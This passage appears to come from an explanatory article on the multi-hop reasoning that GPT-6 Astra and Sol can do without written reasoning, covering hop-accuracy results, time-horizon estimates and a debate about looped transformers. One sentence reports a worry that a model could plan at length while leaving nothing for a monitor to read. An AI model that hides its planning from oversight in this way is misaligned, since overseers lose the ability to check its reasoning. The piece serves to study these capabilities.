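| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Because Astra always answers the first version correctly, it must have stored the facts that all four versions share. Its errors on the others come from the added hops. Replacing the Danube with "the longest river through Ulm" lowers accuracy by 8 points, while replacing Ulm with Einstein's birth city lowers it by 42, so a single success rate per hop would not describe the results. Einstein's birthplace is widely known, so the larger drop is more likely due to the length of the chain than to a missing fact.

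Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. He says that his test is not systematic and that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. Repeated runs of one question also can't show how the model would do on other questions.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tries to express such abilities as the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. It estimates between 8 minutes and an hour for Astra, after adding ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assuming Astra would score zero on them. One commenter objected that nothing in the data supports this assumption. Others worried that a model could plan for that long without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Subramani's results make it hard to convert minutes into hops,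 since he thinks a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer even the questions Astra fails.

He suspects that Astra does well because it runs some of its layers more than once, like the looped networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. But Raschka (2026), in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, cautions that the claim about Astra's design comes from a press report, which may have described the technique incorrectly. He adds that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before each token. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a looped and an ordinary model trained on the same data and using the same amount of computation per token.
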